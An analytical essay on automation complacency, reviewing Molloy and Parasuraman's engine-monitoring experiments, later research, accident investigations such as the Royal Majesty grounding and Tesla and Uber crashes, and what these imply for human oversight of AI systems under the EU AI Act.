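1. An organisation puts a person in charge of a machine because the machine may fail.
2. The more dependable the machine is, the less closely the person watches it.
3. The person is therefore least likely to be watching when the rare failure comes.

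### How far the experiments support the argument

Before the experiments, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a job because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. She concluded from earlier research on vigilance that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An automatic alarm would therefore have to do the monitoring, which raised the question of who would notice when the alarm stopped working. Molloy and Parasuraman's participants had roughly the job of noticing such a failure, since the machine they supervised was itself a monitor.

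The experimenters gave participants the job of monitoring. They did not study why organisations keep a person in charge, or whether a person is the best backup available.

Studies from the 1990s offer little support for the premise that people watch a more dependable machine less closely. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared two constant levels of reliability in 1993 and found no significant difference in detection. In the 1996 experiment, the automation failed once per session for everyone, so there was no comparison with a less dependable machine. Better evidence came later, from Bailey and Scerbo's tests of more reliable automation and Bagheri and Jamieson's recordings of eye movements.

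The experiments directly support the claim that people with other work to do often miss silent failures of automation they have agreed to supervise. Participants in 1993 who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures. The argument that people also miss failures when watching is their only job therefore has to rely on vigilance research, which attributes misses to rare signals and long watches. This restriction may matter little in practice, because organisations often automate a job to free the person for other work.

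The conclusion does not follow for obvious failures. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 climbing out of Perth suddenly pitched up because a software error let a flight computer use data from an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier. The crew noticed at once, disconnected the autopilot and returned safely. They had difficulty understanding the failure and handling it manually, which the engine experiments did not study.

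Even where the conclusion holds, a more dependable machine is not necessarily more dangerous. Suppose a machine fails 100 times a year and its supervisor misses 42 of the failures. If engineers reduce the failures to 40 a year, at most 40 will go uncorrected, even if the supervisor stops watching.

Designers may overestimate how well a human supervisor will back up a machine. Suppose a machine fails once in 10,000 hours and its designers expect the supervisor to miss 17% of failures, as participants did in the 1996 practice block. They will expect one uncorrected failure in about 59,000 hours. If the supervisor misses 42%, as the multitask group did, there will be one in about 24,000 hours. Real equipment will have different miss rates, but designers who estimate them from people doing the job by hand could make the same kind of mistake.

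### How later papers used the experiments

Parasuraman's group responded to its results by changing the supervisor's job. In December 1996, Parasuraman and colleagues published the experiment in which participants took back the engine task for 10 minutes. It appeared in the same journal that had published the single-failure study earlier that year. They called this approach adaptive task allocation. It was model-based if everyone took over at a set time and performance-based if only poor monitors did.

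The performance-based form would be hard to use with very dependable automation. An employer has to identify poor monitors by counting the failures they miss, and automation that fails once a year provides almost nothing to count. Airport security services have a similar problem because screeners hardly ever see a real bomb. Some services address this by adding fake images of weapons to the X-ray screens during normal work. The model-based form doesn't require counting missed failures. But the automation in the experiment failed repeatedly, so it is unclear whether either form would help people catch a single failure.

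In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley defined terms that people still use. Misuse is relying on automation too much. Disuse is neglecting it, commonly because it has raised false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on human performance, which leaves the operator with whatever work remains. Under this definition, a missed failure can be partly the fault of whoever designed the job.

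They said the factors that affect monitoring include workload and the consistency of the automation, which fits the 1993 results, and how noticeable the indicators of the automation's state are. Their abstract's list of factors does not include whether a failure is the first one a person has encountered.

Parasuraman and Riley's explanation of disuse also suggests why designers cannot simply add an alarm for every silent failure. Suppose a fault is present in one of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm detects 99% of faults but also goes off in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks, it will go off for about 99 real faults and about 999 times when nothing is wrong. Someone who finds that ten alarms in eleven are false may well start to ignore them. Parasuraman and Riley thought designers often overlooked how rare the fault was when setting an alarm's sensitivity.

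Misuse covers more than poor monitoring. Gawron describes experiments in which Victor Riley let people choose whether to have a computer classify characters as letters or numbers. Students' use of the automation was fairly low, at 35% under normal conditions and 50% when workload was high, but it did not fall after the automation failed. In a later experiment, a third of the pilots kept using the automation throughout the period when it was failing. Some of them may have known that it was failing, which would make their behaviour quite different from that of a participant who never saw the pointer move.

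In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens included complacency among the effects on the operator that designers should consider when deciding how much to automate. Their model divides automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. The researchers noted that complacency is greatest when the operator has several tasks and less apparent when monitoring is the only one. Someone who cites the experiments to show that people cannot supervise machines can easily omit this condition.

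By then, other researchers were treating the group's results as established. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, published the same year, presents them as "benchmark findings" for a model to explain. None of the findings named in its abstract depends on comparing the first failure with later ones.

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey used the single-failure study to answer the objection that the automation in the 1993 experiment had failed unrealistically often. The study partly answers this objection, because it shows that people still miss failures when there is only one in half an hour. But a machine that fails twice an hour is still far less dependable than most equipment in an airliner.

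Vigilance researchers have instead cited the 1996 paper to support the claim that supervising automation, much like a laboratory vigilance task, is monotonous and requires long periods of attention to rare, unpredictable events. On this reading, the misses could occur even if people did not trust the machine at all.

Even specialists can review the subject without citing the experiments. Gawron reviewed research on automation-induced complacency for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, and cited neither the 1996 study nor the main 1993 experiments. The only work by Molloy and Parasuraman in the reference list is about their questionnaire. The review ends by recommending that designers plan for failure and for "automation use, misuse, disuse, and abuse". Those are the terms of the 1997 paper, which is also missing from the list, so the vocabulary had evidently spread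 further than the experiments.

### Accident investigation

Investigators described failures to monitor long before the engine experiments, so accidents also influenced the laboratory research. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami were busy with a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot had stopped holding their altitude. The aircraft descended into the Everglades. Gawron cites this as an example of distraction causing a failure to monitor.

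Gawron also reproduces a table in which Endsley classified the errors in fourteen aviation accidents, using official reports from 1989 to 1992. Most of the errors concern something the crew or controllers failed to perceive. In two accidents, an automation failure had left the crew without information, and one of these was a crash on take-off with the flaps and slats set wrongly. Only one entry mentions over-reliance, as "over-reliance on defaults", which need not involve a machine.

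The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in June 1995 is closer to the engine task. Soon after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS unit then estimated the ship's position from its speed and heading, without allowing for wind and current, and the autopilot steered by these estimates for more than 30 hours. The ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. In 1997, the US National Transportation Safety Board listed the watch officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system as part of the probable cause.

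The officers missed a fault that lasted for more than a day, which should be much easier to catch than one that lasts 10 seconds. They plotted the ship's position every hour, but they used the figures from the GPS unit, while a separate receiver on the bridge showed the true position. They checked often enough but on the wrong display, like a participant who looks at the green "OK" light instead of the gauges.

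Molloy was working at the NTSB when the single-failure study appeared, and by the late 2010s he directed its Office of Highway Safety, which investigates road crashes. Several crashes it investigated in those years involved drivers supervising automation. His career links the experiments to these investigations but does not show that the experiments influenced the findings, which the Board's members vote on.

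In May 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. Neither he nor the car had braked, although the Board found that he could have seen the truck in time. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The Board attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and to the car driver's inattention, which it said was due to overreliance on automation. It added that the car's design had let him disengage from driving for long periods.

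The National Transportation Safety Board used the word "complacency" in its findings on two crashes in March 2018. In one of them, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian while its operator, who was supposed to watch the road and intervene, was looking at her phone. The Board blamed her failure to monitor, but also listed Uber's inadequate measures against "automation complacency" as a contributing factor. Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one a few months earlier.

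Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. The Board found that a game on his phone had probably distracted him and that he had relied too much on Autopilot. It also found that the car's ineffective monitoring of his engagement had encouraged complacency. He had told his family that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier on earlier trips, so this was not the first failure he had noticed. His case shows that experience of failure does not always stop a driver from relying too much on automation, though one case cannot show how it affects most drivers.

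The investigators could examine phone records and data from the cars, which are better evidence of inattention than a missed response. Showing that the automation caused the inattention is harder, because people also look at their phones in ordinary cars, and some of these drivers might have done so without Autopilot. The engine experiments had a manual baseline, though an imperfect one, whereas a crash investigation has no record of the same driver on the same road without the automation.

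After the Williston crash, the Board recommended that manufacturers find better ways to detect when drivers are disengaged and alert them. Such monitoring avoids the difficulty with performance-based allocation, since a camera can record where a driver is looking even if the automation never fails. But the camera measures only where the driver is looking, and the drivers who hit the garbage bag on the Swedish test track were looking at the road.

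### Over-reliance in AI policy and research

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems classed as high-risk. Providers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand their limits, watch for anomalies, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. The Act calls this tendency automation bias and emphasizes it particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions.

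The Article cites no research, so there is no documentary link between its wording and the engine experiments. It also seems to deal mainly with wrong advice, while the engine monitor failed by omission. The requirement to watch for anomalies is closer to the participants' task.

The experiments give some reason to doubt that awareness is enough. The 1993 experimenters warned participants that the automation was imperfect, but those in the constant condition still missed most of its failures. In 2025, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier questioned the Article on related grounds. They argued that over-reliance also depends on a system's design and the setting in which people use it, and that requiring providers to enable awareness does not adequately address these factors.

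Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. This changes the overseer's job from watching for a possible error to checking every match. Each checker might still be less careful because they expect the other to find any mistake.

Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, consider over-reliance on AI a significant problem in high-stakes settings such as military operations. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* links automation bias to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. These cases show that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but, like incident reports, they provide no detection rate to compare with those from the experiments.

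Laboratory researchers have also continued to study silent failures. Tan et al. studied automation whose reliability drops without notice. They cite Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's 2000 paper as background and write, with a caution that suits the evidence from the 1990s, that high reliability beforehand "may foster complacency".

### Checking a gauge and judging an AI system's output

One objection to applying the engine experiments to AI is that reading a gauge is much simpler than judging an AI system's output. Suppose a nurse checks discharge letters drafted by an AI system, and one letter gives the wrong dose of a drug. A shifted pointer is visible at a glance, but the wrong dose may look as plausible as the right one. The nurse could read every word and still miss the error, because to catch it she would have to compare the letter with the patient's record. Missing it would therefore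 be weak evidence that she had not been paying attention.

Oversight of an AI system may also lack a manual baseline for comparison. Participants in the engine task could do the whole job by hand, and did it fairly well, but an overseer may be unable to do the AI system's work herself, for example if it translates into a language she doesn't read. If she misses an error, she might have missed it no matter how little she trusted the system.

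Some differences make the nurse's job easier. A mistake in a letter does not correct itself after 10 seconds, and she has to open each letter before it goes out, whereas nothing made the participants look at the gauges. She may also find mistakes often enough to keep expecting them. Her situation is more like that of participants in Reichenbach and colleagues' spacecraft simulation, most of whom did not follow the aid's wrong diagnosis, even when it was the first wrong one they had seen.

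But harder judgements can also make over-reliance worse. In Bailey and Scerbo's tests, people got worse at monitoring demanding displays as they gained experience. The nurse saves several minutes each time she trusts a letter without opening the record, while a participant in the engine task saved only a glance. After a few hundred correct letters, she may decide the record isn't worth opening.

The engine task more closely resembles supervising an AI system that acts without waiting for approval. For example, a dispatcher might answer customer calls while supervising a system that reroutes delivery vans all day. If the system fails to react to a closed road and gives no warning, she has to notice this on the map, just as the participants had to notice a shifted pointer. The experiments are a reasonable guide to that kind of job if she can recognise a bad route.
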